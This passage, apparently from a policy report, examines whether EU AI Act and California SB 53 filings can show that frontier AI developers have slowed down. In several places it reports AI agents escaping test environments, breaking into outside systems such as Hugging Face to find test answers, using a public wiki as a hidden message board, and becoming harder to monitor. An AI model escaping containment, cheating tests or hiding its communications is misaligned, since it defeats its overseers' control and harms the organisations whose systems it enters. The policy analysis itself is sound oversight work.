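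The AI Office has to request the files. Each request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and may cover only what is strictly necessary for the Office's tasks under the Act. The Act doesn't oblige developers to slow down, so an official who wanted to know whether a company was keeping a voluntary promise to do so would have to connect the question to a duty the Act does impose, probably the management of systemic risk.

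### Which compute counts

For models near or above the 10^25 threshold, the guidelines use cumulative training compute, which covers everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore go into one total, however many runs the developer considers them to be. The proposed US rule had left open whether to combine them.

The total also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If it builds a model from the weights of earlier models, it must add the compute used to produce those weights. A total of 2.8 × 10^26 operations could therefore come from one entirely new run, or from 1.6 × 10^26 new operations added to the 1.2 × 10^26 already used for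 an older model.

The Commission excludes several kinds of computation, some of which affect how fast a developer progresses. Exploratory research does not count if it improves the model only through what people learn from it. Failed experiments with synthetic data, safety evaluations, and the training of separate reward models do not count either. If a developer moved half its chips from pretraining to experiments on better algorithms, the compute entry for its next model would fall even though research had sped up.

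The exclusion with the largest potential effect concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce what a larger one can do. The compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total. Suppose a developer trains an unreleased model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then distils it into a product whose own total, including the compute used to generate data with the larger model, is 9 × 10^24. The product falls below the 10^25 threshold. It still needs a technical file, but the file's compute entry would not reveal that the larger model exists. An attentive official might infer this from the entry on how the developer obtained its data, which covers models used to generate synthetic data.

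Developers can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time in use, the peak speed of each chip and the percentage of that speed the chips achieved. For the most common kind of large language model, they can instead multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (small pieces of text) and by six. The AI Office can see both numbers to two significant figures, so for such a model it can check one method against the other.

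An estimate is acceptable if the developer believes the true figure is within 30% of the reported one. The second significant figure is therefore less informative than it looks, since a report of 2.0 × 10^26 could mean anything from 1.4 to 2.6 × 10^26. The errors can compound when a reader compares two models. If the true figure is 30% above the first report and 30% below the second, the true ratio between the models is only 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or 54%, of the reported ratio. The reader can be certain that compute rose only if the second reported figure is more than 1.86 times the first. However, a developer that uses the same method twice will probably make similar errors both times, which would make the ratio more reliable than either figure alone.

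This tolerance is meant to help developers check their models against the thresholds, but a company will probably use the same estimate in its form.

### Two successive models from one developer

Consider a developer that trains model A on 50,000 chips for 70 days, starting on 1 October 2025, and releases it on 2 February 2026. It trains model B on 100,000 chips for 80 days and releases it on 1 September 2026. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, of which the developer achieves 40%, and draws 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the cooling. The compute for model A is

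50,000 × (70 × 86,400 seconds) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

The same calculation gives 2.8 × 10^26 for model B. If both models have a complete form, the entries are as follows.

| Entry (model A → model B) | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release in 2026 | 2 February → 1 September | Same | Same |
| Parameters | 1.2 × 10^12 → 2.0 × 10^12 | Over 10^12 → over 10^12 | Over 10^12 → over 10^12 |
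| Training tokens | 1.7 × 10^13 → 2.3 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 → 2 × 10^13 | None |
| Compute (operations) | 1.2 × 10^26 → 2.8 × 10^26 | 10^26 → 10^26 | None |
| Training time | 70 → 80 days | 1–3 months → 1–3 months | None |
| Hardware days | 4 × 10^6 → 8 × 10^6 | None | None |
| Energy (MWh) | 1.2 × 10^5 → 2.7 × 10^5 | Same | None |

The AI Office can see that compute grew about 2.3-fold, and it can be sure that compute grew even if the reported figures are off by the full 30% tolerance. It can also estimate how many chips the developer used by dividing hardware days by the length of the run in days. This gives about 57,000 and 100,000 chips, though the first figure is a little high because of rounding. The extra compute therefore came mainly from a larger cluster and only slightly from a longer run.

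A national authority that looked only at compute and training time could not tell the two models apart, but the energy entry shows that energy use rose 2.25-fold. If the developer used the same kind of chips both times, compute probably rose by about as much. With newer, more efficient chips, it rose by more. The energy entry therefore gives national authorities a fairly close substitute for the exact compute figure, which the form rounds for them.

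Companies that build on the models learn that both have more than a trillion parameters and that they were released 211 days apart. The release dates would already be public.

Suppose the developer planned to start training model B on 1 April. If it starts on time, it finishes on 20 June and has 73 days to test the model before release. If it postpones the start by six weeks, to 13 May, it finishes on 1 August and has 31 days. It can release the model on 1 September in either case, and every entry in the table stays the same. The postponement lengthens the gap between the two training runs from 112 days to 154, but training time measures only the length of each run. The AI Office can work out only that an 80-day run which ended before 1 September must have started by 13 June.

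A later release date is no better a guide, because a developer might train model B on schedule and then spend six extra weeks testing it. Even a precise measure of compute growth is a weak guide to how fast models improve.

### The notice to the Commission

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. That presumption puts the model in the systemic-risk class. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

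That second condition means the notice comes early. Developers allocate chips to a large run well before it starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's compute before pretraining begins and to notify it if the estimate exceeds 10^25. If the developer in the example completed its estimate for model B on 10 March, its notice would be due by 24 March, a week before the planned start. If it completed the estimate on 31 March, the notice could come as late as 14 April, two weeks into the run. In both cases, the Commission would know about the model months before its release.

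The notice should state the expected compute, to two significant figures, and explain how the developer estimated it. The guidelines do not list a start date, a completion date or a planned release among its contents, and do not require the developer to write again if it postpones or cancels the run. The notice for model B would therefore be the same, and would arrive on the same day, whether training started on 1 April or 13 May.

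The Commission can learn more from a series of notices than from any single one, because the interval between notices roughly tracks the interval between decisions to begin large runs. Suppose a developer has sent a notice about every six months, then sends none for ten months. If a gap that long has a 70% chance of occurring when the developer has slowed and a 10% chance when it has not, the likelihood ratio is 7. A reader who initially put the probability of a slowdown at 20% would raise it to 64%.

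The Commission's definition of a model weakens this evidence considerably. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with the large pretraining run and counts everything the developer does to it afterward as part of the same model. A company could spend a year improving one pretrained model with reinforcement learning and release several versions under new names without having to notify the Commission again. It would have to update the technical file, but the AI Office sees those updates only if it asks. If this kind of work raises the chance that a developer that hasn't slowed goes ten months without a notice from 10% to 35%, the likelihood ratio drops to 2 and the reader's probability of a slowdown reaches only 33%.

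Developers may argue in their notice that a model does not belong in the systemic-risk class despite its compute. The Commission wants them to support this argument with achieved or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises adding details such as architecture and training techniques. Capability forecasts submitted before training ends would be excellent evidence of pace, but only developers claiming that their model is not among the most advanced have a reason to submit them. If the Commission accepted the argument, that would confirm that the company was behind the frontier, but not that it had chosen to be.

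### Safety frameworks and model reports

Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks throughout a model's life. The safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the details for signatories. Each signatory adopts a framework that describes how it evaluates its models, which risks it considers acceptable, and what protections it will need as its models become more dangerous.

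The company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so the AI Office can have a new signatory's framework about five weeks after the first notice, quite possibly while the model is still in training.

One part of the framework comes close to a forecast of the developer's pace. The developer divides risks into tiers, often by what a model can do, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions. A developer that had decided to raise capabilities more slowly should give a later date, and the AI Office could compare successive versions of the framework. Each update includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed and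 why.

The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, so it would reveal a large slowdown more readily than a small one. Suppose a company expects to reach the next tier in 6 to 18 months. A six-week delay would change the range to about 7.5 to 19.5 months, and the company could reasonably leave its original estimate unchanged. Halving its rate of progress would change the range to 12 to 36 months, which would be easy to notice. The estimated date could also move back because of a research setback or a new definition of the tier. Developers may base their estimates partly on forecasts made with other companies, so a revision might not reflect any change in the company's own plans.

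A revision might also come late. Signatories must keep their frameworks up to date, but the Code requires a formal assessment only every 12 months after release, or sooner if something has seriously undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it. Its examples are serious incidents and changes that make models riskier. A slowdown would normally make models less risky, so the company would have little reason to do the assessment early.

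Before release, and again in certain circumstances afterwards, the developer carries out a full risk assessment. The developer identifies and analyses each risk, decides whether it is acceptable, adds protections if it is not, and then reports this work to the AI Office. The report can explain why a release was delayed, for example because the model failed a test and needed new safeguards. But it mainly describes safety work on one model and has little to do with when the next training run will start.

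A developer that wanted to convince others it had slowed could still use the framework, by writing in a commitment of its own, such as a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. The Code requires each assessment to record any failure to follow the framework, with reasons. The Commission intends to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so a developer that broke its commitment would have to record this or risk an investigation. The Code does not require such a commitment, but adding one is probably the most direct way to let the AI Office check a voluntary pause.

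### Models that are not on the EU market

The Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This creates some tension with the early notice, since a model in training has not reached the market either. The guidelines address this by calling for a notice from developers that are training, or planning to train, a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing" it on the market.

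A developer that trains a model only for its own researchers therefore has a good argument that it has no duties to the Commission. If it sells the model a year later, the duties apply and cover the model's whole lifecycle, but by then the researchers may have used it to build a successor. The Act covers such internal use only indirectly.

The Commission treats a model as being on the market, even if it is unreleased, when the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that screens customers' requests would probably qualify, while one that only designs experiments for the next generation of models probably would not. A model that does both would seem to qualify because of the screening, which gives the AI Office some room to ask about the experiments.

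A company can also keep a model out of the EU. If it sells the model elsewhere and clearly excludes its use in the EU, it generally does not become the responsible provider, even if a customer ignores the exclusion. The AI Office's files alone might not clearly distinguish a developer that launches its best model only in the United States from one that has stopped developing models.

How far the Act applies to models before release is now in dispute. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have disputed that it does. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently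 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's thinking believe the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If that view prevails, the AI Office will have a stronger basis for asking what developers do with unreleased models, including how they use them to speed up research.

### Confidentiality, powers and fines

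Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information that developers give to the authorities, including in the technical file, the safety framework and answers to the AI Office's questions. A competitor that wanted to know whether OpenAI had slowed could read its training-data summary and look up its release dates, but could not see its compute notices. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of their documentation. A company that had slowed could release its own figures, but as with the US affirmations, the companies most likely to publish are those whose figures support their claims.

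The AI Office can obtain much stronger evidence because it does not have to rely on the standard documents. It can demand further information under Article 91 and get access to models to evaluate them under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, noted that evaluations can take place before release. If the AI Office ran the same tests on each new model from a developer, it could measure for itself how quickly the models were improving, without relying on compute.

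The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with a $10,000 fine under the proposed US reporting rules. The AI Office can fine developers for false, incomplete or misleading answers as well as for breaches of the main duties, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A developer that falsely claimed to have slowed down would be taking a serious risk if it did so in reply to a formal question, though this penalty would not apply to the same claim in a blog post.

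Fines deter false answers only if someone is likely to detect them. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. The signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results, among other things. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

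Insiders may make up for some of this. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with developers to report violations. It resembles the channel that IAPS wanted for the US rule, but it is for breaches of the Act, which do not include starting a training run earlier than promised.

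### Who signed the Code

Google and OpenAI agreed to sign the Code in 2025, but Meta refused, arguing that the rules would stifle innovation, as the CADE Project reported in *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. Anthropic also signed, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still show that it meets the Act's duties, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and it can expect more requests for information. But it does not have to use the Model Documentation Form or give the AI Office a forecast of when it will reach the next risk tier, which makes developers harder to compare. If every signatory promised to slow down and Meta, which has not signed, did not, the AI Office would have less standardised information about Meta than about the signatories, even though Meta would be freer to speed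 up.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 companies and fell into two groups, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. Most recipients had not yet been in informal contact with the Office. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers.

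Incidents have taken up much of its attention since then. In early September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

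In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's break-ins, as Rhein-Zeitung reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Further questions followed in November and, according to Uuk, covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

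On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

None of the questions made public so far is about the timing of training runs or the share of compute that goes to capability research. The closest is about changes in safety practices, and a developer that had paused training after an incident would have strong reason to mention the pause in its answer. That answer would be more credible than a press release because developers can be fined for misleading replies. But it would be confidential, and the AI Office would receive it only if an incident had prompted someone to ask.

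## California's frontier transparency law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Developers have to give the state much less technical detail than they give the EU, and the law does not require them to report compute or training time. But two of its four main filings are public, and one of these, the safety framework, is binding on the company that writes it. A developer could therefore make a promise to slow down legally binding by including it in the framework.

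*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that the state's approach is to trust developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, then have government bodies check what they say. The law therefore prescribes few measurements, and what a developer reports depends largely on what it has chosen to promise.

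### Who the law covers

Who has to file depends partly on how the statute defines a frontier model. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

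The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU also counts pretraining and reinforcement learning in one total. Developers don't have to file anything for a model below the threshold, however capable it is.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. So a company becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a large training run. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenue of $400 million in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026 would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2027, even if it spent all of 2026 on a very large training run.

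Starting a large training run therefore changes a company's legal position, but the company doesn't have to notify anyone. California has no equivalent of the EU's early notice or the proposed US quarterly notice, so the state may hear nothing from the company until it releases the model.

A rich company's first safety framework may be an indirect sign that it has begun its first large training run, because the law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and gives newcomers no grace period. This sign can appear only once per company, and it comes too late for the leading developers, which were publishing frameworks voluntarily before the law existed.

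### The four filings

Most of the filings concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

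| Filing | Who files | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Kept up to date, with a review every year and material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
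| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Cal OES |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### What a transparency report contains

Every frontier developer's report must include seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
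- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), all of this can go into a larger document such as a system card, the safety report that many developers already publish with a new model.

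These items do not include training compute, the date a run started or finished, or the amount of research behind the model. The only date is the release date, which the public would know anyway. The developer in the EU example released model A on 2 February and model B on 1 September. Both models used more than 10^26 operations, so both would need a report in California. Neither report would have to mention that compute had grown 2.3-fold, and model B's report would be the same whether training began on 1 April or six weeks later.

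The summaries of risk assessments come closest to measuring pace because they can show a model's capabilities. If a developer ran the same tests on each new model and published the scores, readers could track progress from one release to the next. But the law lets each developer choose the tests in its own framework, and a developer can summarize the results by stating only that a model stayed below a threshold.

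The number of reports also does little to show whether a developer has slowed. Each developer explains in its framework when it considers a model "substantially modified" enough to need a new report. If two companies each release six updates in a year, one could publish six reports and the other two, only because their criteria differ.

A developer must report on a model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy the model, or build it into their own software. The law requires no report for a model that the developer keeps internal or shares mainly so that someone can help develop or evaluate it.

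### Summaries of risk from internal use

The quarterly summaries partly make up for this, because they cover models the company uses internally, including unreleased ones. The EU has no equivalent regular filing.

The developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law has no fixed list of models, uses or dates that the summary must cover. Suppose a company has a new model ready on 10 February and has promised to wait 14 days before using it for AI research. If it keeps the promise, it starts using the model on 24 February. If it breaks the promise and starts on 10 February, its summary for January to March could read the same.

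The word "any" creates another difficulty, because a developer has to report on a risk assessment only if it does one. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a rule gives companies an incentive to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously if the law sets no minimum for it. California limits this somewhat by requiring the framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages risk from internal use. But a developer with nothing to summarise does not have to send the equivalent of the proposed US affirmation, so a missing summary could mean that the developer had no new model, did no assessment or ignored the law.

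The developer can also replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing. The statute doesn't define "reasonable". A company that moved to a yearly schedule could begin using several new models between summaries.

Cal OES receives these internal-use summaries confidentially and must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The statute allows state officials to share incident reports and employees' reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list the summaries among the documents they may share. The summaries therefore have fewer readers than the other filings, even though they are the most likely to show how a developer uses its newest models. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing because the summaries might contain surprising developments in AI research that the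 federal government would want to know about.

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments of their internal models. A late amendment replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee.

### Why incident reports are rare

An incident report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether the incident was connected with internal use of a frontier model. The last item could alert the state to an unreleased model. A serious incident might also explain why a developer had paused training. But developers will seldom have to file a report, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow.

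Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. They are unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

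Arnold and Llerena apply this definition to the incident of July 2026, when the OpenAI agents that escaped from testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. They think the agents may have used deception in the legal sense, and that the test was not designed to provoke it. They consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to prove, since the attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of Cal OES said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

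A developer can therefore decide whether to tell the public about a similar event. OpenAI disclosed this one itself and later asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had opposed before it passed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident exactly as California's law does. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both laws, and Illinois's, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these elements adds a requirement to disclose training compute, training dates or research effort.

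### A framework the developer must follow

The safety framework is the most useful of the four filings for someone who wants to hold a developer to a slower pace. It must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the protections that apply at each threshold, and the review required before the company releases a model or uses it extensively internally. It must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

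The developer decides what to write under each heading, but it must then publish, implement and comply with the result. Failing to comply is a violation. For example, a company could include a rule that it will not use a new frontier model for AI research until 14 days after completing a risk assessment. The state does not require that rule, but once it is in the framework, a researcher who starts using the model on day three puts the company in breach of California law, which would not happen if the company had made the promise only in a blog post.

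A threshold in a framework can slow a developer even if it isn't defined in terms of speed. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra, a model it was about to release, after the model reached what the company called a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks. The pause was to last until stronger security controls were in place. If a framework spells out such a response, outsiders can tell in advance which results should stop work and what has to happen before it resumes.

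A pledge would also make the transparency report more informative. For each model it releases, a large frontier developer has to summarise the steps it took to follow its framework. If the framework includes a 14-day wait, the summary should cover it, and a materially false statement about complying with the framework is a second violation. But the report may come long after the wait. If a company promises not to begin a training run before 1 January and releases the resulting model in September, competitors may wait nine months for the company's account of whether it kept the promise.

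A public pledge can also be evidence of what a company intends, and its value as evidence depends mostly on how hard the wording is to escape. Suppose 30% of developers that mean to slow down would write a precise pledge into their framework, but only 3% of other developers would, because they expect to break it and don't want the legal trouble. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and a reader who began with a 20% probability that the developer was slowing would move to 71%. If the pledge is so loose that 15% of the other developers would also write it, the ratio is 2 and the reader would move only to 33%.

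### How a developer could get out of a pledge

A company can change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its justification. The law doesn't set a standard that the justification must meet, so a developer could write only that a competitor had pulled ahead. Rivals would still learn that the developer had dropped its pledge, which is more than they would learn from any confidential filing with US federal or EU regulators.

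The 30 days that a developer has to publish a change to its framework is long compared with the slowdowns that developers have announced. Suppose a framework says that the company will not start its next large run before 1 January. If the company removes this sentence on 2 December and starts the run that day, it has until 1 January to publish the change, when the promised delay would have ended anyway. The Attorney General could argue that the published version was binding until the company publicly replaced it, but the statute doesn't settle the point. To make its pledge more credible, a developer could close this gap itself by adding that any change to the pledge takes effect only 30 days after publication.

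A developer could also try to escape its pledge by arguing that it was never part of the framework. The statute defines a framework as technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. A waiting period before internal use, during which staff test a model for dangerous behaviour, clearly fits that definition, but a promise to train fewer models next year might not, unless the company explains how this reduces the risk. An existing proposal would add accounts of how a developer divides its compute to frameworks, and these would need the same explanation.

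In July 2026, KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses leading AI companies, had warned that many frontier developers were quietly walking back their safety commitments. Companies covered by SB 53 should no longer be able to make a material retreat quietly. A reader who saves each version of a company's framework can compare the wording and check any changes against the published justification. This is probably the easiest way for an outsider to use the law.

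### Redactions and the state's annual reports

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full text for five years. A company might well treat the start date of a training run as a trade secret. It could then pledge in its framework not to begin training before a certain date, but redact the date. The state might be able to enforce that pledge, but competitors could not plan around it.

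Incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from employees covered by the law's whistleblower rules are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and rival companies can't obtain them by request. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has a secure portal for submitting incident reports and internal-use summaries, and members of the public can also use it to report incidents.

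From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must publish one on the reports received from covered employees. Both will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. If Cal OES reports in 2027 that it reviewed two incidents linked to internal use, readers will not know whether they happened at one company or two, or whether any company stopped training afterwards. Neither report will cover the internal-use summaries.

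A third report could matter more for pace in the long run. In it, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training begins if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. But it can only make recommendations, and new definitions would not change the list of required disclosures.

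### False statements and penalties

The law also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers may not make such statements about implementing or complying with their frameworks either. These bans cover interviews and blog posts as well as formal documents.

The law's bans on false statements cover a false claim to have slowed if the company presents the slowdown as a way of managing catastrophic risk, for example by saying "We postponed our next training run to reduce the risk of losing control of the model." They probably don't cover a claim like "We are training fewer models this year," unless the company committed to that in its framework.

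The bans don't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A spokesperson who checked the training schedule before announcing a pause would probably be exempt, even if an engineering team had started a training run without permission. This exemption, another of the late amendments, covers only statements, so a developer that breaks a pledge in its framework can't use it as a defence. That is one more reason a pledge in the framework is stronger evidence than an announcement.

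Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable, so a smaller company that publishes no transparency report faces no penalty under this provision.

The statute doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company pledged to wait from 20 November to 1 January and started on 20 November anyway, a court might treat this as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or treat each of the 42 days as a separate violation, with a maximum of $42 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, those maximums are 0.005% and 0.21% of revenue, compared with the EU's limit of 3%. A company that thought a six-week lead was very valuable would probably worry less about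 the fine than about a public lawsuit and the documents it might have to hand over.

### Who would notice a breach

The Attorney General would first have to learn of a violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement therefore relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

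The Legislature had twice considered audits. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits. An early version of SB 53, included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor to assess whether they had substantially complied with their safety protocols, and to send the Attorney General a summary. If that provision had survived, auditors would have had to check compliance with any pledge to slow down that a developer included in its protocols.

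The law instead relies mainly on employees to report problems. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

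The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments that narrowed this group, and the Assembly's analysis confirms that contractors lost their protection. The engineers who schedule the chips are the most likely to know that a training run started early, and many of them would not be covered.

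Those engineers still have some protection. California's general whistleblower law prohibits retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves this protection for people who are not covered employees. An engineer who reveals that a company broke a promise in a blog post may have no good reason to think it broke the law, but one who reveals a breach of the published framework does. Putting a pledge in the framework therefore makes it safer for a developer's staff to reveal that the pledge was broken.

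### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first alleged breach

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, and soon faced a complaint that the release broke the new law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI gives this rating to models it considers capable enough to help cause significant cyber harm, particularly if they are automated or used at scale.

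A transparency report can reveal much more than a release date and a list of languages. In the system card published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI explained why it had not applied an extra set of safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI argued that a model needs these safeguards only if a high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

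The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the high cyber rating alone required the safeguards, so OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework. It added that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework's wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

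OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the system card was meant to clarify it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI's concession weakens its position more than its interpretation does. If a developer can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model, the framework restrains it much less than the text suggests. Such a clarification may also be a material modification of the framework, which the company would have to publish and justify. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release, which seems a reasonable standard for any company that wants others to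 rely on its commitments.

A pledge to delay "significantly more capable" models would invite the same dispute over definitions, and the developer would again be the one with the test results. A pledge of "no pretraining run above 10^26 operations before 1 January" would leave much less room for interpretation, but a developer could get around it more easily, by making the run slightly smaller.

The system card contains much less information about OpenAI's pace. The disputed passages concern what the model can do and which protections it needs. The company's benchmark results showed a marked improvement in coding over earlier models, which suggests that its released products were getting better quickly. But the results don't show how long the improvement took to develop or whether OpenAI was already using a stronger model internally.

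### Enforcement since the summer

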